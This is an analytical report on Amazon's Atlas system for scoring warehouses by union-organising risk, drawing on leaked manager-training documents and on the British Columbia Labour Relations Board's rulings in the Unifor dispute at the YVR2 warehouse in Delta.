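# Reactions to the allegations that Amazon's Atlas system monitors union organising

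## What the documents say about Atlas and how they became public

Atlas is Amazon's internal framework for scoring its warehouses by the risk that workers will form a union or take other collective action, such as a walkout. Each site gets a labour score between 100 and 900, and a lower score means a higher perceived risk. Outsiders learned of the system through a labour case in British Columbia, in which Unifor, a Canadian private-sector union, obtained internal Amazon documents. Press reports on the documents began in June 2026 and multiplied in September and October. Many of the unions, workers, labour writers and lawyers who responded accused Amazon of using artificial intelligence to spy on its staff. How accurate that accusation is depends on what the documents contain, and people who have read them disagree on a few important points.

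### The case in British Columbia

YVR2 is an Amazon warehouse in Delta, near Vancouver, with about 800 employees. In July 2025 the British Columbia Labour Relations Board, the provincial tribunal for disputes between employers and unions, certified Unifor as the bargaining agent there. Amazon and Unifor then failed to agree on a contract, and Unifor accused Amazon of further unfair labour practices. During hearings on those complaints, Unifor asked the board to consider four internal Amazon documents. Amazon called them "legally irrelevant", and in May 2026 the board sided with Amazon because Unifor's original complaints had not raised training. On 1 June The Logic, a Canadian business publication, published Sagan's *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity* (2026), which described both the documents and the ruling. Phan Nay's *Inside the Amazon Decertification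 Campaign* (2026) recounts that on 4 August the board sent the contract dispute to first-contract arbitration, in which an arbitrator settles the terms of a first collective agreement.

The board kept the documents out of the union's case, but the press could still report on them. Benjamin Fong, of the Center for Work and Democracy, wrote in Jacobin's *How Amazon Busts Unions, in Its Own Words* (2026) that they had come out in public hearings, no seal order covered them, and Unifor gave him a copy. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, written for the news site Truthout, adds that Amazon had to hand them to the board and the union. The August arbitration order is very unlikely to have brought the documents to light, since Sagan was already quoting from Amazon's documents in June, but Rosenblum could easily suggest otherwise by mentioning the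 order just before the disclosure. Sagan's four documents and the file that Fong and Rosenblum read look like the same material, since both include the warehouse tiers and the advice to managers to find "informal leaders" among the staff.

Jacobin, Truthout and two British outlets all link to the same online copy of the file. The file came from one party to a legal fight, but its source matters less because Amazon does not deny, in the replies the press has quoted, that the documents are its own. Amazon does dispute what Atlas is for.

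### What the file contains

Most of the file, more than 100 pages, is training for managers in Canada on how to respond to organising. The Atlas material starts on page 19. Breese (2026) calls that part an appendix in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*, an article for the British site openDemocracy. An appendix would not usually appear so early in such a long file, so the file may be several documents combined, which would fit Sagan's count of four.

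Amazon defines Atlas there as a "labour risk framework" for evaluating "emerging workforce issues, labour union targets, and internal or external labour threats". Amazon has since described it as a way to see where associates, its word for warehouse workers, need more support. Much of the data would also serve that purpose, but the definition refers to unions as targets. The stated uses include staffing decisions, resource planning and "standard actions", all to reduce risks to what Amazon calls its "labour structure".

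### From raw data to a score

Amazon feeds "hundreds of data points" into Atlas. Rosenblum gives the fullest list. It includes ordinary warehouse records, such as completed training, staff tenure and turnover, health and safety incidents from first-aid cases to serious injuries, and indoor and outdoor temperatures. It also includes the local minimum wage, other local economic conditions, and how close the warehouse is to another workplace with union activity. Breese adds earlier industrial action at the site.

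The rest consists of things workers have said or written. Amazon asks anyone at a computer or workstation device a question about work every day, and Atlas includes the answers. It also includes feedback about managers, comments on Amazon's internal electronic feedback board, Voice of the Associate, and posts on Reddit, a public forum. Amazon's stated aim in collecting these is "to understand the tenor of the discussion at the site level".

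Few items on this list concern unions directly. A hot building with high turnover and many injuries would presumably get a worse score even if nobody there had mentioned a union. This supports Amazon's account that Atlas points to workplaces with problems, but it also means that Amazon treats ordinary complaints about working conditions as an early sign of organising.

According to Rosenblum, AI then analyses the comments for phrases and "common keywords", so that managers can do a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". The analysis also covers the number of upvotes and other reactions to a comment, and whether they are positive, negative or neutral. An angry post that fifty colleagues endorse should therefore count for more than one that nobody answers, although no account of the file explains how the weighting is calculated. The purpose, in Amazon's words, is to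 "look around corners to identify developing themes" and to "tailor strategic responses".

*Amazon's Organizing Map*, by the labour journalist Alex Press (2026), gives an idea of the system's output. It reports Amazon's own finding that comments on Voice of the Associate were mostly negative in every region it tracked over three months. In 60 percent of North American regions, the leading theme was treatment by process assistants, the hourly workers who help to direct other warehouse workers. Amazon's summary mentions favouritism, disrespect and rudeness. These findings are about regions rather than named individuals. None of the published accounts defines "worker population", which could mean a whole warehouse, a night shift or a dozen people in one department.

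Amazon also logs organising itself when managers detect it, recording it as an "employee relations event" with a severity score. Employee relations staff handle grievances and responses to organising. High-severity events include signing union cards, going to management as a group with demands, protests, sickouts and work stoppages. These records depend on what managers notice, so a campaign they didn't notice would show up only through its side effects, if at all.

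A mathematical model combines all of this into one score for the site, which Amazon calls the "Labor Continuity Score". Lower scores mean more unrest, the reverse of what most people would expect of a risk score. A score of 100 means a site is in open revolt, while 900 means little is going on, and the document states that higher is "better" for the company's leaders. Nobody has reported the model's weights, so it is impossible to tell from the published accounts whether one signed union card affects the score more than a month of bad temperatures, or by how much.

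### The five tiers

Amazon sorts its sites into five tiers, from Tier 1, where "future activity is imminent", to Tier 5, where there is "no immediate perceived risk". Tier 3 covers sites where the company considers labour activity possible. Rosenblum writes that Amazon's union specialists focus on Tiers 1 and 2.

Readers of the file disagree about how a site gets into Tier 1. Rosenblum and Breese present the tiers as five ranges of the labour score. Fong says the forecasting score moves sites in and out of Tiers 2 to 5, with Tier 2 running from 200 to 300, while Tier 1 is for sites where card signings and campaigns are already under way. Press describes Tier 1 the same way, as Sagan did in June. The individual entries support their account. For instance, Amazon's note on one site records a "Card Solicitation Attempt" by the Teamsters, the American union that has made Amazon a major target.

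If Fong is right, the Tier 1 list, which has had most of the attention, shows where Amazon already knew that workers were organising, something it could learn without a forecasting model. The prediction happens in Tier 2 and below. For example, Sagan says that a spike in negative chatter on the company's feedback platform and on Reddit could put a site in Tier 2.

Amazon also compares the figures from month to month, so someone reading the spreadsheet can see how a site is doing and whether it is getting better or worse.

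Going by what people have reported from the file, Atlas uses less AI than the headlines suggest. Rosenblum reports that AI is used to search for phrases and keywords, and Fong reports that machine-learning models analyse the daily survey answers, which managers then receive as summaries. Both tasks involve processing text. The severity scores, the tiers and the monthly comparison look like ordinary scoring that a spreadsheet can do. The labour score is the central part of the system and the hardest to classify. Fong calls its method a "mathematical forecasting model", Rosenblum writes of "mathematical modeling", and Breese calls Atlas as a whole an "in-house AI forecasting tool". These descriptions would fit a model that learned its weights from past union drives, but also one whose weights were typed in by somebody in employee relations.

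### One entry: LDJ5

LDJ5 is a sorting centre on Staten Island, New York, across the street from JFK8, where workers voted in 2022 to form a union. Rosenblum describes LDJ5's row in the 2024 spreadsheet in some detail.

The document begins with grievances, chiefly "bathroom breaks, equipment, rest breaks, leadership/management, temperature". Amazon also measures temperature, so a hot week at LDJ5 could presumably count twice, as a reading and as a theme in the comments. The proximity data would probably count against the site as well, given what had happened at the site across the road.

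Amazon also noted "internal activists", meaning workers who were organising at the site. LDJ5 was in Tier 1. The monthly comparison, which comes last, lists the site as "Risk Increase" in a bright red box.

The spreadsheet marked the threat at four of the Tier 1 sites as high enough to justify sending the Rapid Response Team, a group of managers and employee relations staff who travel to places where organising is under way. Rosenblum does not name the four, so it is unclear whether LDJ5 is among them. His account describes the complaints, the activists and the red box, but not the calculation that connects them. It also omits LDJ5's labour score and the size of the monthly change.

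### The sixteen Tier 1 sites and some of the others

In 2024, Amazon had 16 warehouses in Tier 1. Fourteen were in the United States and Canada, including LDJ5, YVR2 in Delta and Amazon's main North American air hub. The other two were in England: BHX4, near Coventry, and EMA4, a £500 million robotic warehouse in Sutton Coldfield, on the edge of Birmingham. Novara Media's *Amazon 'Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions'* (2026) gives the reasons Amazon recorded for both. The table lists them alongside the American entries Press published.

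| Site | Tier | What Amazon recorded | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWF1, Rock Tavern, New York | 1 | The Teamsters and a group called SWF1United; complaints about pay, time off in bad weather, and shortages of harnesses, scanners and batteries | Press |
| DDT6, Pontiac, Michigan | 1 | Card solicitation involving the Teamsters; safety and leadership problems | Press |
| KSBD, San Bernardino, California | 1 | "Internal Activists"; complaints about pay, management and safety culture | Press |
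| BHX4, near Coventry, England | 1 | An active organising campaign | Novara Media |
| EMA4, Sutton Coldfield, England | 1 | Previous strike action | Novara Media |
| DJT6, Riverside, California | 2 | Complaints about the required pace of stowing and picking goods | Press |
| DIL3, Chicago | 2 | Favouritism by managers | Press |
| BHM1, Bessemer, Alabama | 2 | Weekly shifts and attendance | Press |
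| SOR3, Portland | 2 | Women's restrooms | Press |
| SNJ1, Woodland Park, New Jersey | 2 | Music playlists and noise | Press |

The Tier 1 rows fit Fong's reading well. Workers at Coventry went on strike in January 2023, the first in Britain to do so against Amazon, so news reports alone would have been enough to put that warehouse on the list. The Tier 2 rows are harder to explain. An argument over playlists seems unlikely to have brought a New Jersey warehouse within one tier of open organising. Either the complaint reflected a larger problem, or the other inputs contributed most to the rating.

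### Do the forecasts come true?

No published account includes a test of Atlas's accuracy. The closest thing to one is Press's observation that DJT6 in Riverside, which had the lowest labour score (223) of the Tier 2 sites in the documents, has since had three walkouts, the latest on 2 September 2026.

That prediction was correct, which is some evidence for the model because it ranked DJT6 as the site most likely to move up, but DJT6 is only one warehouse. Press reports no comparable follow-up for the other Tier 2 sites, and nobody has published the number of walkouts at sites that Amazon placed in Tiers 4 and 5. DJT6 is weak evidence if one warehouse in five has a walkout within two years whatever its score, and much better evidence if hardly any do. Bessemer doesn't help test the model, because workers there had already been through two union elections when Amazon compiled the data. San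 Bernardino doesn't help either. More than a hundred workers walked out there in July 2024, but the data come from the same year and the accounts give no month, so the entry may date from after the walkout.

A proper test would compare every site's score on one date with what happened there over the following year or two. Even that could mislead, because Amazon uses the tiers to decide where to act. If its staff go to a Tier 2 warehouse, fix the restrooms and talk people out of signing union cards, a correct warning would look like a false alarm.

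The spreadsheets describe only 2024, and Amazon may have changed the inputs, the model or the tiers since then. It still seems to use Atlas. When openDemocracy asked about the system in October 2026, Amazon's spokesperson described in the present tense what it helps the company do.

### How the reports spread

Sagan's article of 1 June came first. It described the Tier 1 and Tier 2 lists but did not name Atlas, and it drew little of the reaction that came in the autumn. Fong's article appeared in Jacobin on 14 September, and Socialist Project, a Canadian left-wing site, reprinted it on 23 September. Press, writing on 16 September, credited Fong and added the entries for individual warehouses.

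Truthout published Rosenblum's article on 30 September. Rosenblum, a colleague of Fong, concentrates on Atlas and refers readers to Fong for the manager training. The article put AI at the centre of the story and spread most widely. The Real News Network reprinted it on 1 October and Socialist Project on 5 October. Resilience's *Amazon is deploying AI to spy on its workers and bust unions* (2026), dated 13 October, is the same text.

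Collins (2026) reported the story for TechRadar, a technology news site, on 8 October in *Amazon accused of using 'Orwellian' AI-powered union surveillance system*. Novara Media attributes the word "Orwellian" to GMB, a British general union, so GMB had probably made its accusation by then. Breese's article for openDemocracy followed on 16 October and added the names of the two English warehouses, interviews with a Coventry worker and a GMB organiser, a lawyer's comments, and Amazon's denial. Novara Media's article of 19 October takes its quotations from openDemocracy and GMB, and its link to the Amazon file still includes openDemocracy's referral tag. Portside reprinted Novara Media's article on 23 October as *Amazon 'Uses AI in Warehouses To Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions'* (2026).

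The twelve publications, five of which are reprints, all rely on the same set of documents, so a claim about Atlas that appears in six places may well have a single author.

Some of the coverage is imprecise about what Atlas ranks and where it operates. Novara Media opens with the accusation that Amazon uses AI to "track employees and rank how likely they are to form unions". The labour score ranks warehouses, as the article explains a few paragraphs later, but Portside's summary of the reprint repeats the opening. Rosenblum and TechRadar's headline both describe the system as operating "around the world", but every warehouse that these reports identify is in the United States, Canada or England.

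## Unifor's response and its case against Amazon in British Columbia

Unifor, which gave the file to Fong and Rosenblum, was Amazon's opponent in the case that led to the file's disclosure, so it commented on the documents as a party to the dispute. The evidence about what happened at the warehouse in Delta is better, because the Labour Relations Board heard both sides and ruled.

Justin Gniposky, Unifor's director of organising, is the union's main voice on the documents. He told Sagan for the June article that Amazon's manager training was teaching people "how to manipulate, harass workers into making a specific choice". He also accused Amazon of "fear mongering" over a section headed "Facts to Utilize", which warned that strangers from a union might turn up at workers' homes. Gniposky said home visits were not part of Unifor's drive. Brad Glasser, an Amazon spokesperson, replied that the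 company "has followed the law" and that employers may legally talk to staff about unions.

Gniposky's best-known statement appeared that autumn in Rosenblum's article on Atlas, which Socialist Project and others reprinted. He said the documents "pull back the curtain" on what workers had been telling the union for years. He said Amazon sees workers "as property" and treats their right to unionise "as a threat to be managed and then eliminated".

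The word "managed" is fair because Amazon's own definition of Atlas mentions "labour union targets", and the system's stated purpose is to reduce risk. "Eliminated" is an inference about what Amazon does with the scores, which the reported parts of the file don't confirm or rule out. "Property" is rhetoric that nothing reported from the file supports.

The training slides also include instructions for managers not to threaten staff, interrogate them, promise them changes or spy on them. These instructions help Amazon, but they count for less because the board has already found that Amazon broke the law in Delta.

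Unifor's other leaders have made much the same accusation without mentioning Atlas. In Unifor's *Labour board slams Amazon and orders first contract arbitration*, published in August 2026, western regional director Gavin McGarrigle said Amazon sees unions as "an existential threat to ruthless and unsustainable workplace management". The union's November statement on its first contract doesn't mention Atlas either. Unifor's public case against Amazon is mostly about hiring, pay and bargaining.

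### The drive and the Rapid Response Team

Unifor began talking to Amazon workers around Vancouver on 21 June 2023 and started collecting signed union cards four months later. In British Columbia, a union can get a vote if 45 percent of the workforce signs cards, and The North Star (2025) explains that it wins certification automatically at 55 percent. The number of cards needed therefore depends on the total number of employees, which the law doesn't oblige an employer to reveal during a drive.

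In February 2024 Amazon sent its Rapid Response Team to YVR2. Press, drawing on the board's 2025 ruling, writes that the team's managers, who came from elsewhere in Canada and the United States, "pulsed" workers, which meant talking to them one at a time. Workers who were away got phone calls described as "wellness checks".

Amazon said the team was there to find and fix workplace concerns. The board found that Amazon sent the team partly because of the union campaign, and that the calls were meant to tell employees about the organising drive. Amazon's explanation could still be partly true, since a team can fix problems and campaign against a union at the same time, but the findings are much harder to reconcile with the phrase "wellness check".

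On 10 April 2024 Unifor applied to represent workers at two fulfilment centres, including YVR2. It withdrew six days later, saying Amazon had reported a "suspiciously high" number of employees. McGarrigle said the union now knew exactly what it had to do next. Unifor applied again for YVR2 on 21 May.

### Fifty hires and 400,000 units

The board later found that Amazon had tried to increase the number of employees at YVR2 to dilute the union's support. Suppose, for example, that a warehouse has 800 workers and 440 of them, or 55 percent, have signed cards. If the employer hires 50 more people and none of them signs, support falls to just under 52 percent. The union then needs 28 more cards to get back to 55 percent and avoid a vote.

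Amazon then looked for more goods to send through the building so that the new employees would have work. Press quotes messages between Jeffrey Ho, a regional finance manager, and Sharath Nair, who ran the site. Ho asked whether Nair needed more volume. "I need volumes," Nair answered, and ninety minutes later Ho reported that "we are working on driving volume". They discussed routing an extra 400,000 units through YVR2 and acknowledged that this would get them fifty new hires.

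That is 8,000 units for each new worker. The order of events is more damaging than this figure. A warehouse normally hires because it expects more goods, but the board found that Amazon wanted more workers first and then sought goods to justify hiring them.

### What the board found in 2025

The British Columbia Labour Relations Board issued its decision, 2025 BCLRB 131, on 10 July 2025. Vice-chair Gurleen Sahota found that Amazon had hired unnecessary employees and that this had "both the impact and purpose of impeding the union's organizing drive". Sahota also found a "lengthy and pervasive anti-union campaign". In the board's *Amazon Canada Fulfillment Services, ULC* (2026), associate chair Andres Barker wrote that the campaign had included anti-union messages, improper inducements and one-to-one meetings held by a "specialized field team", presumably the Rapid Response Team. Barker called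 the artificial hiring the most significant finding.

Vice-chair Sahota certified Unifor without a vote, reasoning that after conduct this serious it would be hard to find out what employees really wanted. Sahota wrote that "no other remedy" would deal with the consequences or deter a repeat (The Tyee, 2025). The board also ordered Amazon to allow paid meetings between workers and the union.

The board granted this kind of certification, called remedial certification, only 13 times between 2014 and 2024, according to Canadian Lawyer's *BC labour board's certification of Amazon union represents rare move for province*. Before 2019, a union had to prove that it would probably have won majority support if the employer had obeyed the law. A government-appointed committee warned in 2018 that this test rewarded employers who "hit hard, hit early", and the province changed it to let the board certify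 a union where it considers this just and equitable.

Nobody has established how many YVR2 workers wanted Unifor in 2024. The board found that Amazon had made this too hard to determine, not that a majority supported the union. Amazon has used the lack of a vote in its arguments ever since.

Amazon told Daily Hive that the decision was "wrong on the facts and the law". It asked the board to reconsider and lost in August 2025. The reconsideration panel was, if anything, harsher. It compared padding the employee list to a union submitting fraudulent membership cards, and called the hiring an attempt to "frustrate or defeat" the province's Labour Relations Code. Amazon then challenged the certification in the Supreme Court of British Columbia.

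Amazon later argued that the board had objected to the volume of its messages, not their content. That is Amazon's own reading, but the ruling is limited. Employers in British Columbia may say they would rather not have a union, and the finding on communications concerned a campaign that went much too far. It doesn't make every anti-union slide in the manager training illegal.

### The missing pay rise

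Amazon normally reviews wages every year at all its sites. After certification, it raised pay at its other warehouses in the area but not at YVR2. In February 2026 the board found that this broke section 45(1)(b) of the Code, which freezes working conditions after a union wins certification. The freeze preserves the employer's usual practice, which at Amazon included the annual wage review. The board ordered Amazon to give YVR2 the same increases as the other sites.

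The Maple, a Canadian news site, expected the back pay to cost Amazon more than $1 million. In February, Unifor also spoke of a million-dollar ruling, but by August it was calling the ruling "multi-million dollar".

Unifor described the decision to withhold the rise as punishment. Amazon said it had simply interpreted the law differently, and pointed out that the board had not found anti-union animus (hostility to the union as a motive). Barker's summary records no such finding, but he did write that workers would have understood that they missed the review because of the certification. That would make it harder for a new union to show that it is worth having, whatever Amazon's motive.

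### Bargaining and the mediator's report

Unifor, Rosenblum and The Maple date the start of bargaining to December 2025, but the board's decision gives an earlier date. Unifor served notice in October, and the two sides met on about eleven days between then and February 2026.

Before the talks, Unifor collected workers' views and listed workload, speed-ups and "rampant favouritism" among their main concerns. Favouritism also appears in Amazon's own summary of worker feedback across North America, part of the same file as Atlas. The two sides shared an understanding of what bothered workers but disagreed over whether the union should have any say in it.

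A mediator, Mark J. Brown, joined in March, met the parties over five days and reported on 1 June. He criticised Amazon on two main points:

- **Productivity.** Amazon wanted Unifor to agree that its current rules on productivity, quality and inactive time were reasonable. Amazon would also keep the right to change them to match its other warehouses in the province, none of which had a union contract. It told Brown it would "never" move. Brown wrote that this "neuters the union from any input".
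- **Wages.** Amazon didn't table a wage offer until the third day of mediation, after Brown had asked for one more than once. Brown thought this slowed everything else, because nobody could cost the rest of the contract.

Brown also noticed an inconsistency. Amazon wanted to tie YVR2 to its other warehouses on productivity, but it refused to do so on wages.

Amazon had an answer to each of these. It said that Unifor had asked for the better of two wage rates, not for parity, and that Amazon had presented its other monetary proposals before Brown arrived. Its best point was that Unifor had already accepted an attendance clause with the same structure as the productivity clause, so the structure could hardly be outrageous. However, Unifor had accepted that clause only on condition that Amazon accept the union's productivity proposal, which Amazon did not do.

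Brown recommended that someone with the power to impose terms settle the contract. Unifor accepted the recommendation and Amazon rejected it, which left the decision to Barker.

### The August 2026 order

Amazon asked Barker to send the parties back to negotiate, with the right to strike or lock out if they failed. This is normal in British Columbia, where the board strongly prefers that the parties negotiate a first contract themselves. Amazon called the dispute ordinary hard bargaining. It said that six months was not long for a first contract and that the conduct that led to the certification was more than two years old. It added that the extra hires still worked there and did nothing to stop Unifor from bargaining.

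Amazon also argued that a lockout is a form of expression, so compulsory arbitration would violate its freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It invoked the workers' right to strike as well. In *The Odyssey*, David Doorey, a professor of work law at York University, recommended this part of the argument to "fans of the absurd", given Amazon's record with unions.

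Barker ordered arbitration on 4 August. He relied on section 55(7.1) of the Code, which lets the board consider how the parties behaved before and after a remedial certification. The provision dates from 2019, and no written decision had yet discussed it in a first-contract dispute. Barker found that the hiring, the anti-union campaign and the missing pay rise had together damaged the union's standing with the workers and its ability to bargain. He said he would have reached the same result under the older test, because the dispute was "bitter and protracted" and a strike or lockout would probably make it worse.

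On the right to strike, he answered that Unifor represents the workers who hold that right and had itself asked for arbitration. He accepted that the lockout might count as expression but held that arbitration was a proportionate limit in this case.

Barker based his order mainly on what Amazon had done outside the bargaining room, and he did not decide whether the productivity clause was reasonable. The Maple reports that the board blamed the impasse primarily on Amazon's bargaining conduct, but that was the mediator's conclusion, which Barker quoted at length. *BC labour board strips Amazon of lockout right, orders arbitration* (Wilson, 2026) quotes Barker's warning that a remedial certification should not lead to arbitration by default.

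Unifor's August statement has a similar problem. In it, Unifor claims that Amazon wanted to negotiate "indefinitely", although Amazon had asked for an option that included strikes. That option was less useful to Unifor than it sounds, however, because the union would have needed a strike vote from a workforce whose make-up Amazon had manipulated.

### A contract, and two ways it could fall

On 13 November 2026, veteran arbitrator Jim Dorsey gave YVR2 a three-year collective agreement, the first for Amazon workers in North America. Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026) reports that hourly pay rises to C$29 by the end of the agreement, severance goes up to 18 weeks, and workers with ten years of service get an extra week of holiday. Seniority will also decide who works on public holidays.

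Amazon said that most of the terms resemble what workers already had and that workers had not been allowed to vote on the deal. ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026) also reports its complaint that union dues could reach C$1,064 in the first year and leave some workers worse off. For someone working forty hours a week all year, that is about 51 cents an hour. Whether Amazon is right about this depends on the first-year pay rise, which neither side has included in its published summary.

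The contract is in force, but Amazon has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to overturn the arbitration order, which could end the contract. Amazon has also asked the court to suspend the contract until the board decides a separate application to remove the union. The contract could also end if the board grants that application.

Some YVR2 employees filed that application once the certification was a year old, the earliest the law allows. The board held a vote and has kept the ballot box sealed while it considers whether Amazon's conduct has tainted the process. Doorey explains that if the board opens the box and the union has lost, both the certification and the contract end. Unifor had already accused Amazon of slowing the talks until workers could decertify. The timing is consistent with that accusation, but also with workers losing patience after a year without a contract.

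The British Columbia Labour Relations Board has issued at least one more ruling between Unifor and Amazon since August. Its *Decisions* page lists 2026 BCLRB 316, on a request to reconsider decision 274, but does not give the subject. On 27 November, Unifor's *Amazon workers head into peak season with a union contract* (2026) still described the contract as in place.

### Atlas in the rulings

Barker's August decision doesn't mention Atlas, its tiers or its labour scores, and neither does his summary of the 2025 ruling or Press's account of that ruling. The 2025 panel very probably did not have the Atlas documents, because Unifor offered them in hearings on later complaints, and the board refused them in May 2026. Gniposky called that refusal "concerning" and said the union might ask for reconsideration.

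Unifor won certification, back pay and a contract without relying on the allegations about Atlas. The rulings support the union's general view of Amazon, but they don't show that the scoring system played any part in what happened at YVR2.

Atlas might have prompted Amazon to send its Rapid Response Team to YVR2, its warehouse in Delta. Amazon put Delta in Tier 1 and marked four sites in that tier for the team. Press suggests that the YVR2 story fills a gap in the file, which doesn't show how Amazon acts on the risks it identifies. The story shows what the team does when it arrives, but the only evidence of why it came is the board's finding that the union drive was a factor. Amazon hardly needed a model to notice the drive, since Unifor had announced in the autumn of 2023, months before the team appeared, that it was signing cards.

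Connecting the two would require YVR2's score from early 2024 and a message showing that a manager acted on it. Unifor may get another chance to seek this evidence. It had four more unfair labour practice complaints before the board in August, and a new one could raise Atlas as well as the manager training, which the original complaints had left out.

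## How Benjamin Fong and Alex Press read the documents

Fong and Press both wrote about the file before Truthout ran a headline mentioning AI. Fong's article is about how Amazon fights unions, while Press's newsletter is about what unions could do with Amazon's research.

Neither writer is neutral. Press tells unions to look at the list of warehouses. Fong is associate director of the Center for Work and Democracy and heads a research project on large logistics employers. The center's *Labor and Logistics* describes the project's aim as finding industrial "seams", places where workers could gain real leverage over a company.

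### Fong's argument

Fong begins with Ford, which nearly ninety years ago kept a private security force to beat up union supporters. He argues that Amazon instead uses "empathetic listening" and "fine-grained surveillance", which may work better than violence because Amazon applies them so systematically. He calls the result "manipulative and mathematical". "Manipulative" fits the way Amazon trains managers to talk to staff, and "mathematical" fits the labour score.

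His own examples support this only in part. Before turning to the documents, he lists three places where workers organised or tried to, and Amazon's response was not empathetic in any of them. At JFK8 on Staten Island, Amazon has refused to bargain, even after the National Labor Relations Board, the American federal labour agency, ordered it to in April 2026. In Queens, drivers at a delivery contractor sought a union and Amazon cut the contractor's contract. Near Montreal, Amazon closed a unionising warehouse and then left Quebec altogether.

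Perhaps the listening comes first and the harder measures are for places where it fails. That would fit all three cases, but it makes the claim about effectiveness hard to check, because the successes would be warehouses where no union drive ever started, and those look the same as warehouses where nobody wanted a union.

### What Amazon teaches its managers

The training lists many ways for managers to hear from staff, including the daily question, the Voice of the Associate boards, all-hands meetings, huddles before a shift, walks around the site called "gembas", and even birthday parties. Fong concedes that this sounds innocuous, but he changes his mind at the next slide, where Amazon moves on to union drives.

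That slide introduces TIPS, which stands for Threaten, Interrogate, Promise and Spy, the things managers must not do. Telling workers they will be fired for mentioning a union is a threat. Offering someone a job as a process assistant in return for the organisers' names is a promise. Press picks out the example of spying, in which a manager overhears workers planning a union meeting at the local Applebee's, a restaurant chain, and suddenly decides to eat there for the first time.

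FORE covers what managers may do, and stands for Facts, Opinions, Rules and Experiences:

- **Facts.** The main one is that nothing a union promises is guaranteed. Sagan found another in the documents, that workers would have to pay dues even if they had not signed a card or voted for the union.
- **Opinions.** Amazon values a direct working relationship with its employees.
- **Rules.** Managers should not change any work rules during a drive.
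- **Experiences.** Managers can talk about a union experience that they or someone they know had. Amazon adds: "Do not make up stories if you don't have one!!"

Fong finds the part about rules confusing, but it makes sense alongside the ban on promises. Relaxing a rule during a drive may look like using favours to win support, and tightening one may look like retaliation. The British Columbia board's finding of improper inducements at YVR2 shows that the risk is real.

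These two restrictions also give Amazon a good reason to want early warning. Managers have to be careful about offering improvements once a drive is under way, but before it starts they can replace the broken scanners or fix the restrooms without that concern. If Atlas can identify a site six months before anyone signs a card, Amazon has six months to make those repairs.

Much of the rest of the training is about being nice. Managers should learn workers' names, ask about holidays and remember a daughter's soccer game. In one-to-one conversations they follow a script but try not to sound scripted, and they acknowledge people's emotions to reduce their "resistance to logic". One slide is a quotation about feelings attributed to the poet Maya Angelou, though both writers think it is probably not hers.

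Fong compares Amazon's rehearsed conversations with influential workers to a mirror image of the workshops that unions run for organisers. It's a good comparison, and it makes it harder to call Amazon's approach manipulative, because organisers practise these conversations too. But Amazon also has managers tell workers that they could lose overtime, promotion and transfers to other sites if they unionise. Unlike a co-worker, who has no control over any of these, a manager may have quite a lot.

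The advice on "informal leaders", employees with influence over their colleagues, comes closest to the conduct that TIPS forbids. According to Sagan, Amazon asks managers to interact with them frequently, in the hope that they volunteer useful information. It adds that they can be "leveraged" by managers to share facts about the union with co-workers. So a manager can't ask who is behind the union drive, but can spend a lot of time with the person most likely to know and wait for them to mention it.

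### Slides written for Canada

Press cautions that Amazon prepared these slides for managers in Canada. The company repeatedly reminds the managers that provincial law protects organising and limits what they can do during a campaign. Press writes that management can be more aggressive where employers have more freedom to campaign.

Fong calls the British Columbia training "undoubtedly much tamer" than Amazon's training elsewhere, and thinks it "near certain" that managers in jurisdictions with looser laws get more strident instructions. This is a guess, since he had no American or British slides to compare, but the file contains one piece of evidence for it. Sagan reports that Amazon describes Alberta and Ontario as giving employers more freedom to express their opinions, and that it expects managers there to say that unions are not the best choice for its employees. Within Canada, at least,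 Amazon asks managers to say more where the law allows it, but what it tells managers in Alabama is still unknown.

This caution applies much less to Atlas than to the slides. The spreadsheets also cover American and English warehouses, so a reader can use them as evidence about those sites without assuming that managers there attended the Canadian training.

### Is this just ordinary management?

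The obvious defence of Amazon is that good employers ask their workers what is wrong. In its summary of the feedback, which Press quotes, Amazon blames rude and unfair treatment by process assistants for "a toxic workplace environment and overall low morale". That is frank for a company writing about itself. A personnel department with no interest in unions would want to know this, and workers would presumably want it to know.

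Fong's observation about the order of the slides is weak evidence against this defence, because a training course on employee relations would naturally cover both feedback and labour law, and one has to come after the other. Amazon's use of the answers is much better evidence. As Press points out, the company trains managers to approach people with care while turning those people's answers into a measure of labour risk. If Amazon only wanted to improve its warehouses, it would not need to know how close each one was to a union campaign.

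Amazon could have both purposes, which is consistent with Press's paraphrase of Fong that the company solicits feedback "in part" to gauge unrest. For many complaints the motive hardly matters, because a repair such as fixing the women's restrooms in Portland would help the workers who use them even if Amazon made it purely to keep a union out.

The difference matters for complaints that are expensive to fix. If workers want a slower pace, granting it costs money every day, while sending a few persuasive managers for a month costs much less. Both might improve the labour score, but only a slower pace would give workers what they asked for. To judge Amazon's motives, one would want to know how it responded to the complaints, and the published accounts of the spreadsheets contain almost nothing about that.

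### From a tier to a team

According to Press, Fong observed that the file leaves out how Amazon uses its employee relations staff once it has rated a site as risky. Rosenblum, however, says the spreadsheet marks four Tier 1 sites as justifying a visit from the Rapid Response Team.

These statements are probably compatible. A note that a site justifies a visit is a recommendation, or at most a decision. It doesn't show whether the team went, how many people it included, how long they stayed or what they said to workers. Fong's observation is consistent with the note if "how" means any of those things, but it would be wrong if he meant that the file contains no link between the risk ratings and the staff.

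Rosenblum's figure also shows that being in Tier 1 was not enough to bring in the team, since Amazon marked four of its 16 Tier 1 sites. Somebody, or some further rule, selected those four, possibly based on the severity of recent events, the size of the building or a regional manager's opinion.

If Fong is right that the forecasting starts at Tier 2, the accusation that Amazon uses AI to stop unions before they form needs evidence from Tier 2 sites. No one has reported that any of those sites was marked for the team.

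### Press's map for unions

Press is more optimistic and suggests that the Teamsters "could do worse than read Amazon's own research", because Amazon has gone to great trouble to find out where its workers are unhappy and why, and the results are now public.

The Teamsters would not learn much from the Tier 1 list. Workers at SWF1 in Rock Tavern had petitioned, marched on management and held a practice picket on Cyber Monday in 2023. Workers at DDT6 in Pontiac had gone on strike during Amazon's Prime sale that July. The union publicised both actions on its own website. Press finds Tier 2 more interesting because it lists places where Amazon expected trouble and a union might not have.

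For those sites, an organiser gets a shortlist and a subject to raise first: favouritism at the Chicago warehouse, shifts and attendance in Bessemer. That could save weeks of asking around. But the complaints date from 2024, and some of the people who made them have surely left. Amazon may also have dealt with the problems since, especially if Atlas works as intended.

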